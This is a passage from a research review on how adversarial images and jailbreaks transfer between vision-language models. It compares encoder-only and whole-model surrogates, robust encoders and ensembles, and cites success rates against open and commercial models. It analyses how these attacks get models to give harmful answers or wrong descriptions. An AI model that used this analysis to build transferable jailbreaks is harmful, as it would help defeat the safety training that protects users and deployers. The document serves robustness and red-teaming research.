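F_S^{s}\cap F_V \approx F_S^{s}.
$$

Greater freedom harms transfer only if most of the solutions it adds are specific to the surrogate. This condition does not depend on the total number of possible inputs.

The experiments that inserted perturbations after the projector further weaken the counting argument. In LLaVA-1.5, the vectors at that point contain about seven times as many numbers as the image. If the failures were caused only by how many values the attacker could change, perturbations there should have transferred worse than adversarial images, but Gupta and colleagues found that they transferred better. The results with soft prompts also weaken the argument, because the prompts worked on close relatives of the surrogate and failed on other models, although the attacker could change the same number of values in both cases.

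### The cost of prescribed wording

An end-to-end jailbreak usually optimises the input to make the surrogate give one prescribed answer, although many differently worded answers would serve the attacker as well. Yang and colleagues measured how much this restriction hurts transfer between text-only models, which have no image encoder or projector that could affect the result. They optimised pieces of text on Llama-3-8B and tested them on seven other language models.

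With the usual objective, the average success rate on those seven models was 18.4%, so a small search space does not guarantee transfer. When Yang and colleagues removed the mismatch between the prescribed wording and the way the model would answer, the average rose to 44.8%. Also dropping the requirement on the later words raised it to 50.3%, but dropping that requirement alone lowered the average from 18.4% to 14.1%. With Llama-2-7B as the surrogate, removing the mismatch raised the average from 20.5% to 49.3%.

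Most of the gain came from weakly defended victims. Removing the mismatch raised success on Vicuna from 17.8% to 88.1%, but on GPT-4 only from 5.8% to 10.7%. The revised attack also changes the request that the victim receives, so some of the gain may come from the new text rather than a better search. Reduced overfitting does not account for all of the gain either, since the full method raised success on the surrogate itself from 31.5% to 85.2%.

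For images, Cui and colleagues come closest to testing the objective and the search while keeping the surrogate fixed. They removed parts of UltraBreak one at a time, always using Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in percent. The last column leaves out LLaVA-1.6, on which the attack text was nearly as successful without an image.

| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Four victims | Three victims, without LLaVA-1.6 |
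|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text without an image | 10.2 | 25.5 | 4.3 |
| Unconstrained image, rewarded for meaning | 63.3 | 29.9 | 13.1 |
| Constrained image, rewarded for exact wording | 57.7 | 40.2 | 23.9 |
| Constrained image, rewarded for meaning | 72.7 | 57.6 | 45.9 |

The unconstrained image raised success by 53 points on the surrogate but by only 9 on the three victims. With both changes, the gain on the victims was 42 points. The surrogate, the victims and the accompanying text were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a whole VLM can be a much better surrogate than the plain attack suggests. The comparison did not include an unconstrained image rewarded for exact wording, which would have been closest to the attacks that failed in earlier studies.

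The constrained images also contained patterns resembling text, while the unconstrained ones had no recognisable structure. Cui and colleagues argue that VLMs with different designs learn to read text and shapes, so many models recognise such patterns. If they are right, the constraints helped by steering the search towards content that different encoders and projectors have all learned to pass on. A defender of the narrower projector view would expect the same result.

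### Sharp losses and surrogate-specific features

Overfitting may also show as a sharp loss around the finished image, meaning that a small change to the image or to the model's weights makes the loss rise steeply. Such an image works on the surrogate only if almost nothing changes, so it may fail on a victim model, which always differs somewhat from the surrogate.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found this pattern in jailbreak images made on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The finished image had a loss close to zero. Changing its pixels by a further 0.03 in an unfavourable direction raised the loss above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Perturbing the model's weights by only 0.0002 also made it fail.

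Lin and colleagues then tested which features the images relied on. At several layers of the model, they blended the internal features of a successful jailbreak image with those of an ordinary picture. At layer 31, the attack still worked when 40% of the blend came from the ordinary picture, but at layer 11 it worked only when more than 90% came from the jailbreak image. They conclude that the images depend on model-specific features in the early layers. Part of this difference could arise without overfitting, because a change at layer 11 passes through many more layers before it affects the answer.

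They also removed bands of spatial frequency from the images, ranging from coarse structure to fine detail. Midway through the optimisation, the attack depended mainly on coarse structure, which carries most of a picture's meaning. Later it depended increasingly on fine detail, and by the 750th step, removing a single high-frequency band made it fail. This is fairly direct evidence that a longer search can make an image more dependent on patterns with little meaning for other models.

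Correcting both problems helped only modestly. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 53% to 64% on the open VLM Idefics3 and from 5% to 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. On GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corrected attack's success rate never exceeded 19% on any of three benchmarks. These rates come from trying up to 100 different images per request, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used a single image for all requests. With one image per request, the success rate rose from 36% to 42% on Idefics3 and stayed at 26% on LLaVA-1.6.

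Sharpness seems to explain failures between similar models better than failures between separately trained ones. It fits the gradual failure that Schaeffer and colleagues saw when they trained the same VLM for longer, since each checkpoint differed only slightly from the last. Two VLMs with separately trained language models differ by much more than a small weight perturbation, so a flat loss around the surrogate is weak evidence about the loss in the victim.

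The results of Cui and colleagues also suggest that sharpness isn't the whole explanation. They plotted the loss along two random directions in image space and found that rewarding meaning gave a much smoother surface than rewarding exact wording. They also report that their constraints made the surface more irregular. Yet the constrained image made with the exact-wording reward transferred better than the unconstrained image made with the meaning reward (40.2% versus 29.9% on the four victims). A smooth loss may help the optimiser find a good image without determining whether that image transfers.

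Other recent work explains the overfitting differently. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes it to earlier attacks' reliance on a single final-layer representation, while Lin and colleagues attribute it to the early layers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) studies models such as CLIP, which learn joint representations of images and text, and examines whether the surrogate's gradient contains components that do not help against other models. If such components limit transfer from these models too, an encoder surrogate also needs a good search, and a language model that writes answers is not the only source of overfitting.

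### What a better search leaves in place

A defender of the projector view can accept all these gains. Suppose that surrogate and victim share an encoder. Take the two models' gradients $g^S$ and $g^V$ with respect to its features, as before, but pointing towards the wanted answer. Split each into a common part $c$ and a part peculiar to that model:

$$
g^S=c+u^S,\qquad g^V=c+u^V,
$$

where $c$, $u^S$ and $u^V$ are mutually perpendicular. An attack that moves the features a distance $\alpha$ along $c$ and $\beta$ along $u^S$ then has the approximate effects

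$$
\text{surrogate: } \alpha\lVert c\rVert+\beta\lVert u^S\rVert,
\qquad
\text{victim: } \alpha\lVert c\rVert .
$$

An overfitted search gets most of its success from $\beta$, which has no effect on the victim. Better constraints or a better objective can make the search rely more on $\alpha$, but they cannot lengthen $c$, which depends on how much the two models' projectors and language models agree. If they agree very little on a given task, even an ideal search on the surrogate will have little effect on the victim.

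Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with nearly identical VLMs support this reply, because the model with two-stage training resisted images made with the same objective and search that worked on closely related models.

UltraBreak's result is also consistent with such differences, since its image succeeded less than half as often on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V as on the surrogate. These two models may also have stronger safety training, so the gap does not measure the projector's contribution. The choice of surrogate still mattered, since Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and was weaker when they made the image on LLaVA-1.6.

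Text jailbreaks are a cleaner test of how the attack and the surrogate combine. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 language models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an earlier version of their work on shared representations. They scored each prompt's strength on a model by the average harmfulness and usefulness of ten answers. A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on a second model better when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

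Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This made each model's representations more similar to those of the model it imitated, and the same set of jailbreak prompts transferred better. Since the prompts had not changed, neither a new objective nor a better search can explain the improvement.

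## Experiments that change the encoder and keep the language model

The encoder view and the projector view imply different results when researchers put different encoders into the same VLM design. If transfer depends on the encoder, adversarial images should work across versions only when their encoders are related. If each model's projector blocks transfer, related encoders should make little difference, because each newly trained version has its own projector.

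### Four encoders in one framework

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) were looking for a defence against adversarial images. They compared versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that all used the language model Vicuna-7B but had different encoders. The four encoders were the ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14; FARE, a copy of that network fine-tuned to resist adversarial images; and ViT-H and ViT-G, two larger networks trained on adversarial images at a much greater scale.

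The adversarial images were made end to end on each version, with the untargeted attack by Schlarmann and Hein mentioned earlier. It lowers the probability of several correct captions or answers, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. The table gives COCO captioning scores on 500 pictures at a budget of 8/255, with one column for each victim model.

| Images made on | CLIP | FARE | ViT-H | ViT-G |
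|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| ViT-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| ViT-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Images made on the FARE version cut the CLIP version's score by 64%, while none of the other eleven transfers cut the victim's score by more than a fifth. On VQAv2, the same transfer lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 44.5%, and no other transfer lowered it by more than 6 points. At 4/255, the FARE images still cut the CLIP version's captioning score by 30%, and no other transfer lowered the score by more than about 7 points.

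Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder mainly determines transfer. They report strong transfer among CLIP-based models and between ViT-H and ViT-G, limited transfer across these two groups, and no benefit from the shared language model. The figures clearly support the last point, but the evidence for the two groups is weaker. Images made on ViT-H did slightly more harm to FARE (18%) than to ViT-G (14%), and images made on ViT-G did about equal harm to ViT-H and FARE. On VQAv2, images made on either ViT-H or ViT-G did more harm to the other of the two than to the remaining victims, but only by a point or two. Differences that small may be noise, since accuracy on one set of images attacked at 4/255 was a point higher than on the clean ones.

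FARE images worked on CLIP, but CLIP images removed less than 3% of FARE's score. How closely the encoders are related also cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. FARE, like ViT-H and ViT-G, was trained to withstand small perturbations. An attack may therefore fail on any of these three victims because the victim is robust rather than because its encoder is unrelated to the surrogate's.

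The CLIP version had no such protection, so it is the most informative victim. Images made on ViT-H and ViT-G removed only 12% and 10% of its score, while images made on FARE removed 64%. How closely the encoders are related therefore seems to matter, although the ViT-H and ViT-G images were also weaker on the models they were made on, where they removed about three fifths of the score, compared with about five sixths for FARE images.

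Malik and colleagues trained a new projector and fine-tuned Vicuna for each of the two large encoders, so those versions differ in their projectors and language models as well as their encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a different training recipe alone could stop a jailbreak from transferring, so some of the failures here may arise after the encoder.

Comparing the CLIP and FARE versions may better isolate the encoder's effect. Malik and colleagues say users can plug FARE into a finished VLM. If they used it that way, the two versions had identical projectors and language models, and changing the encoder's weights was enough to make the images made on CLIP almost completely ineffective. But the later paper on this work suggests that every version was fine-tuned.

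That paper, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, shares three authors with *Robust-LLaVA*, and its transfer table repeats the 2025 numbers to the second decimal place, with new names for the two large encoders. It is therefore not an independent replication, and its new evidence is about robustness.

### Two encoders at once

Malik and colleagues also built VLMs with two encoders, each with its own projector. They attacked these models end to end at 4/255 with a simpler version of the attack. On COCO, the score under attack was 93.2 with ViT-G alone and 12.4 with CLIP alone. With both encoders it was 18.1, close to the score for CLIP alone. Pairing ViT-G with FARE gave 64.8, close to the 61.1 for FARE alone, and pairing it with ViT-H gave 94.4.

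In the version with ViT-G and CLIP, one encoder could withstand the attack, but disrupting the other was enough to spoil the caption. The language model did not switch to relying on the robust encoder's features, because its training on clean pictures had not taught it to.

In another test, the attacker made adversarial images on an ensemble of six vision models, including SigLIP and several versions of ViT, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. GPT-4 judged whether the VLMs' descriptions of 100 images still named the main object. The VLMs with ViT-H and ViT-G were 10% to 12% more accurate than the next-best VLM with a robust encoder. Their resistance extends to images made on other networks, but this test doesn't show which differences between encoders stop an attack.

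### What a robust encoder gains and costs

Changing an encoder's robustness is also a way to test how much the rest of the VLM depends on it. Developers usually do this through adversarial training, which solves

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].
$$

The inner step finds a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ on picture $x$ with label $y$. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed picture.

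FARE adversarially fine-tunes CLIP for only two epochs on ImageNet, using an objective that needs no labels and keeps its features close to the original's. Keeping the features close lets FARE replace CLIP in existing models, but limits how robust it can become. ViT-H and ViT-G were instead adversarially pretrained on image–text pairs from the web, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The 2026 paper adds AdvXLCLIP-L, which had only the adversarial pretraining and is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder.

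The table gives that paper's averages over two captioning and four question-answering benchmarks, before and after a strong end-to-end attack at 8/255. The ViT-B encoder was adversarially trained only on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
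| ViT-B | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| ViT-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L lowers the clean captioning score by about 4 points and retains three times as much score under attack as FARE, but the attack still removes more than half of its score. Reading accuracy also drops sharply with some encoders, which is not visible in the averages. On TextVQA, clean accuracy falls from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with ViT-G, but only to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

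The paper attributes these gains to the image–text pairs and cites ViT-B's poor results as evidence that scale without text is not enough. But ViT-B is smaller and was trained on far less data, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of text from that of scale.

A further experiment kept the encoder fixed and applied adversarial training to the parts after it. With ordinary CLIP, this training lowered the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack stayed near zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the attacked scores rose from 41.6 to 43.5 on captioning and from 25.9 to 30.2 on questions, while the clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points. Training the encoder along with the other parts lowered the attacked captioning score to 35.1.

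This is some of the best evidence that disruption depends mainly on the encoder. A projector and language model trained to cope with attacked images could not recover the picture from CLIP's damaged features. However, the training changed the language model only through LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights, so full training might have recovered more.

The paper's second argument comes from adding random noise to the attacked image before it enters the model. With CLIP, noise raised the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features after the projector from 0.53 to 0.71, and captions improved. With the robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level. The paper concludes that the vulnerability passes mainly through the encoder. Noise is a poor test of that claim, because every change to an image passes through the encoder, even one that exploits a quirk of the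 language model, so noise could disrupt attacks on either component.

### Disrupting an answer and dictating one

A robust encoder also protects against attacks that force a VLM to output specific text. Malik and colleagues tried to make each VLM output one of three chosen sentences, using 25 pictures per sentence. They succeeded every time on the CLIP version, even at 2/255. At 8/255 they succeeded 12% of the time on the FARE version and never on the ViT-G version. The 2026 paper reports that such attacks mostly succeeded at 8/255 on a version of FARE retrained for higher-resolution pictures, so FARE's protection appears to be fragile.

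Malik and colleagues also repeated the toxic-text attack of Qi and colleagues with about 1,200 prompts. At a perturbation of 16/255, the CLIP version gave 573 toxic answers, the FARE version 274 and the ViT-G version 139. At 128/255, far beyond the perturbations in FARE's training, the FARE version gave more toxic answers than the CLIP version (626 against 541). They give no count for unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how many of these answers the attack caused.

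In these tests the attacker had full access to the victim, so they don't measure transfer. But they rule out the simplest explanation, that the encoder matters only for disruption and the later parts only for dictated text. A more plausible explanation follows from the earlier approximation that a small shift $\Delta z^V$ in the victim's features changes the log-probability of the wanted answer by about $g^V\cdot\Delta z^V$. The encoder limits the length of the shift, while the projector and language model set the gradient $g^V$, which determines which shifts favour that answer.

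A robust encoder keeps the shift in its output small, which protects against both kinds of attack. If the encoder allows a large shift, an attacker who wants to dictate the model's text still has to shift the output in the right direction, as in the two-dimensional example. An attacker with full access to the model can search for that direction, but one working on a surrogate cannot.

This would reconcile the results of the encoder swaps with the jailbreaks that failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder. The table lists the relevant results.

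| Shared by both models | Images that spoil a description | Images that dictate harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, but not language model | Captioning scores fall by over 90% (Mei and colleagues) | No transfer (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Language model, but not encoder | Mostly weak transfer (Malik and colleagues) | No transfer (Schaeffer and colleagues) |

None of these studies varied both the component and the goal, so the reconciliation depends on comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. Mei and colleagues optimised on the encoder alone, while the other two teams optimised on whole VLMs. Only Schaeffer and colleagues set no perturbation budget.

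The jailbreak column alone also gives little evidence about which component is responsible, because the images failed whichever part the models shared. The results would look the same if the goal were too hard to transfer. The evidence that the projector and language model are responsible comes from Schaeffer and colleagues' nearly identical VLMs, where changing only the later parts weakened or stopped the transfer.

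### Robust encoders as surrogates

An encoder that makes a VLM harder to attack can also help an attacker. Mei and colleagues compared images made with VEAttack, their encoder-only method, on ordinary CLIP and on two robust versions, FARE and TeCoA. TeCoA's adversarial fine-tuning used ImageNet labels. The table gives COCO captioning scores. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 16/255 for the last three models attacked.

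| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on CLIP did the most damage to the VLM that used CLIP, but hardly affected the versions with robust encoders. Images made on either robust encoder did more damage than CLIP images to every other victim model. FARE images cut MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, mPLUG-Owl2's by 33% and Qwen-VL's by 27%, while CLIP images cut them by 43%, 6% and 5%. OpenFlamingo showed the same pattern as LLaVA across the three encoders.

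Making encoders more robust strengthens the defence but also gives attackers better surrogates. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band, a strip with a twist that joins its two sides into one.

The researchers attribute the effect to the kind of change each encoder requires from the search for an adversarial image. Ordinary CLIP reacts to faint, fine-grained patterns, so the search can succeed with patterns specific to that network. FARE ignores many of these patterns, so the search has to change features that carry meaning, which other encoders also use. To support this explanation, the researchers tracked how far the patch tokens moved during 100 steps of the search. Images made on FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while images made on CLIP barely moved FARE's.

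FARE's training was meant to produce the second of these observations, so it does little to explain why FARE's images transfer. The first is harder to reconcile with the explanation. FARE images moved CLIP's tokens even further than CLIP's own images did, yet the captioning score was 38.7 with FARE images and 3.7 with CLIP's, so larger shifts don't account for the damage by themselves. The measurements also don't show whether the shifts carry meaning, as the explanation centrally claims.

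A more robust encoder isn't always a better surrogate. FARE withstood attacks made on it better than TeCoA did, but TeCoA images did more harm than FARE images to all three versions of LLaVA, including the one with FARE. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, ViT-H and ViT-G were more robust than FARE, but their images did far less harm than FARE images to the CLIP version. The ViT-H and ViT-G images still transferred more widely than CLIP images. They removed between 10% and 18% of the score on every other victim, while CLIP images never removed more than 3%. Images made on a robust surrogate seem to transfer somewhat to most victims, and strongly when its encoder is also closely related to the victim's.

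The one strong transfer found in both studies, from FARE to CLIP, was about equally strong in each. At 8/255, FARE images removed 64% of the CLIP version's captioning score when Malik and colleagues sent the gradient through the language model, and 66% when Mei and colleagues left the language model out. Including it therefore seems to have made little difference for this pair of encoders. However, the surrogate and victim both used Vicuna, so fitting the attack to that language model would have done little to reduce transfer.

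## Direct comparisons of encoder surrogates with whole-model surrogates

Adversarial images made on FARE worked about equally well on CLIP whether or not the gradient passed through a language model, but FARE and CLIP are closely related. An attacker who targets a commercial model usually doesn't know which encoder it contains. If encoder-only attacks transfer better only because the surrogate and victim share an encoder, their advantage should shrink when the victim uses a different encoder. Encoder-only attacks should still keep an advantage on such a victim if passing the gradient through a language model also makes images transfer less well.

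Zhang and colleagues ran encoder attacks and whole-model attacks on the same pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the victim model had a different encoder, most of the encoder attack's advantage disappeared in captioning but not in classification.

### Captions from five open models

Zhang and colleagues again used Schlarmann and Hein's end-to-end attack, running it through the whole of BLIP-2 and testing the resulting images on other VLMs. They made the encoder-only images on CLIP ViT-L/14, using three earlier methods. The first, here called the caption attack, lowers the similarity between the picture's features and the text features of its description. Attack-Bard moves the picture's features away from those of the original. VT-Attack moves the features of individual tokens away from their original values, and also disrupts the picture's overall meaning and the relations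 between tokens.

The table gives the ASR for captioning in percent.

| Victim model | Its vision encoder | End-to-end, on BLIP-2 | Caption attack | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.4 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 31.6 |
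| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 23.2 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

On LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which contain the surrogate encoder, the encoder-only attacks beat the end-to-end attack by 10 to 40 points. On the other three victims, the caption attack and Attack-Bard are within 3 points of the end-to-end attack in either direction. Only VT-Attack stays ahead, by 5 to 9 points.

With 1,000 pictures, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, but VT-Attack's lead probably isn't. The choice of judge adds some uncertainty, because when four VLMs judged captions for the same 100 examples, pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues also don't report a captioning ASR for unaltered pictures. A judge may reject some ordinary captions, so part of each success rate may not be due to the attack.

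VT-Attack's lead may come from its design rather than its surrogate. Schlarmann and Hein built their attack to work on the model it is optimised on, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it for transfer. A longer search would probably not have helped that attack much, since Zhang and colleagues report that it stopped improving fairly early.

The paper's own encoder-only method, Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), outperformed VT-Attack, reaching 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, 41.2% on InternVL3 and 33.2% on Kimi-VL. Part of that lead comes from GDA's looser budget. With the same limit on every pixel, GDA reached 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3, still 4 and 12 points above the end-to-end attack. An encoder-only attack can thus outperform an end-to-end attack without sharing the target's encoder, but this comparison did not include an end-to-end attack refined for transfer to the same degree.

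The encoder-only attacks were also faster, as VEAttack was in Mei and colleagues' tests. The three earlier encoder-only attacks took 5.6 to 9.7 seconds per picture, compared with 28.4 seconds for the end-to-end attack.

### When both attacks have to cross between encoders

The encoder-only images' large leads on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo are confounded, because Zhang and colleagues changed the method and the encoder together. They made the end-to-end images on BLIP-2, which has an EVA-CLIP encoder, so those images had to transfer to the target models' CLIP ViT-L/14, whereas they made the encoder-only images on CLIP ViT-L/14 itself.

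Another of their experiments allows a fairer comparison, because the encoder-only images also had to transfer between encoders. They repeated the encoder-only attacks on three other encoders and tested the images on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the captioning ASR in percent.

| Surrogate encoder | Caption attack | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (same as LLaVA-1.5) | 41.8 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
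| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| SigLIP | 19.8 | 24.6 | 28.4 |
| DINOv2 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The end-to-end attack through BLIP-2 scored 28.4% on the same victim. When their surrogate encoder differed from LLaVA's own, none of the three earlier attacks beat that score, and most fell below it. The lead of 10 to 18 points on LLaVA-1.5 therefore seems to come from matching the encoder rather than from leaving out the language model.

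Two details make this comparison less exact. The caption attack and VT-Attack have identical results on CLIP ViT-B/16, with every similarity score matching to four decimal places, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. BLIP-2's encoder may also be more closely related to LLaVA's than some of the alternatives, such as DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. If so, that would have helped the end-to-end attack.

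GDA beat the end-to-end attack when it used two of the other encoders, scoring 36.6% with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 34.2% with SigLIP, but GDA had a looser budget. With DINOv2 it scored only 19.6%.

Transfer in the opposite direction was about as weak. The three earlier encoder-only attacks, made on CLIP ViT-L/14, succeeded on BLIP-2 26.0% to 27.6% of the time. The end-to-end images had been made on BLIP-2 and tested on LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its encoder. The success rates in the two directions differ by less than 3 points, although only the end-to-end gradient passed through a language model. This comparison provides no evidence that the language model's gradient reduced transfer, but it is not a controlled test because the two victims may not be equally easy to fool. A controlled test would need an encoder-only attack on BLIP-2's own encoder, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

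### Classification and question answering

The encoder's advantage is clearer in classification, which Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 images. The next table shows results in percentages. It excludes victim models that contain CLIP ViT-L/14 and includes two commercial models whose encoders are not public.

| Victim model | No attack | End-to-end, on BLIP-2 | Caption attack | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack |
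|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.6 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 47.0 |
| InternVL3 | 17.2 | 45.4 | 55.2 | 51.8 | 61.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 13.4 | 28.0 | 42.2 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 12.4 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0 | 15.4 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 27.4 |

Zhang and colleagues call these figures ASRs, but an ASR would be zero for unaltered pictures, so they are probably ordinary error rates.

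All three encoder-only attacks beat the end-to-end attack on all five victims, by 6 to 25 points. A shared encoder cannot explain this lead, at least on the three open models. This result is the study's best evidence that an encoder can be the better surrogate even when the victim uses a different encoder.

However, the end-to-end attack may have been weak at this task. It produced an error rate of 82.8% on BLIP-2 itself, the same as VT-Attack images made on CLIP ViT-L/14. An attack with access to the whole victim model would normally do better than one that has to transfer. In captioning, the end-to-end attack did do better on BLIP-2, with 84.4% compared with 27.6% for VT-Attack. The end-to-end loss may have made BLIP-2's answer less likely without moving the image far from its category. Mei and colleagues' sample captions for end-to-end images also retained some of the original content.

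On the reading benchmark TextVQA, the two kinds of attack raise error rates by similar amounts. On GPT-4o, for example, the end-to-end attack raised the error rate from 19.4% to 38.0%, and the three earlier encoder-only attacks raised it to between 37.6% and 41.4%. The largest difference on any of the eight victim models is about 5 percentage points.

This task barely separates good attacks from bad ones. On Kimi-VL, every attack raised the error rate from 8.0% to between 51% and 57%, including methods that were adapted from attacks on image classifiers and did poorly at captioning. Perhaps almost any change of this size makes small text hard to read, in which case the near-tie is weak evidence about surrogates.

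The average that Zhang and colleagues print for the end-to-end attack on this task is misleading. They give 62.6%, which is higher than the average for any of the three earlier encoder-only attacks, but the eight results in the same row average 59.2%, which is lower than all three.

### Which parts of the picture an attack changes

Zhang and colleagues attribute weak transfer to models relying on different parts of an image. CLIP's attention poorly predicted LLaVA's, so they used Grad-ECLIP, which ranks image patches by how much they contribute to the match between an image and its text description.

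Grad-ECLIP computes the similarity between picture and description in CLIP, then backpropagates it to the class token. Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $i$, $v_i$ the information that the patch passes on, and $h$ the gradient of the similarity with respect to the class token's output. The patch's score is

$$
s_i=\alpha_i\,(v_i\cdot h).
$$

A patch therefore scores highly only if CLIP attends to it and its content improves the match with the description.

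Overlap is easier to interpret as the share of patches that two selections have in common. If each map selects a fifth of the patches and their overlap is $o$, that share is $2o/(1+o)$. LLaVA's top patches shared 36% with Grad-ECLIP's text-based map, compared with about 20%, the chance level, for CLIP ViT-L/14's own attention. With SigLIP, the share rose only from 27% for CLIP's attention to 28% for Grad-ECLIP. The text-based map therefore predicts LLaVA's top patches better than CLIP's own attention does, but it is hardly better at predicting those of another encoder.

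Zhang and colleagues also found that hiding the image patches Grad-ECLIP ranked highest removed more of the original keywords from captions than hiding the same number of patches at random. VT-Attack largely misses these patches. The 20% of patches whose features it changed most overlapped with Grad-ECLIP's top 20% by only 23%, compared with 45% for GDA.

GDA's figure is higher partly by design, because GDA uses Grad-ECLIP to choose where to change the image. A better test is to remove that choice and spread the budget evenly, which lowered GDA's ASR by 6 to 8 points on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. This supports the explanation, although spreading the budget evenly also stops GDA from exceeding 8/255 in some places.

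An example with a dog shows how transfer between encoders can fail. The earlier attacks often shifted the surrogate encoder's explanation map away from the dog, but when Zhang and colleagues drew the map with a different CLIP encoder, it stayed on the dog. GDA shifted the map on both encoders.

This explanation does not account for the results of the end-to-end attack, which had no clear advantage on any victim except BLIP-2, the model used to make the images. If LLaVA relies on regions that an encoder's attention does not reveal, a gradient through a whole VLM should identify better regions to attack, because it reflects which patches affect the answer. Perhaps whole VLMs also rely on different regions from one another. Zhang and colleagues compared LLaVA with encoders and with Grad-ECLIP, but not with a second VLM, so we cannot tell from their figures.

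### An early test on Bard

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already compared the two kinds of surrogate on a commercial model, Google's chatbot Bard. Both attacks tried to make Bard describe pictures wrongly, with a budget of 16/255. The image-embedding attack, which is the Attack-Bard method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, used several vision encoders and moved the picture's features away from the original's. The text-description attack optimised the picture through whole VLMs to make them return a chosen sentence.

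According to the project's code page, *Attack Bard*, the image-embedding attack succeeded on 22% of pictures and the text-description attack on 10%, compared with 0% for unmodified pictures. Bard declined to answer for 5% of the pictures made with the image-embedding attack and 1% of the others.

The encoder surrogates did twice as well as the whole-model surrogates, but they were used in an untargeted attack, while the whole-model surrogates were used in a targeted one. Untargeted attacks are easier, so the difference in goals may explain as much of the gap as the difference in surrogates.

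The success rate also varied with the model attacked. *Attack Bard* reports 26% for Bing Chat, 45% for GPT-4 and 86% for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but does not compare the two methods on these models.

### CLIP ensembles on newer commercial models

Later attacks on commercial models mostly use ensembles of encoders. Zhang and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders and randomly varied the input image during the search so that the attack would not depend on one exact version of it. The table gives the captioning ASR in percent for untargeted attacks.

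| Victim model | Caption attack | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 45.7 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 81.7 |

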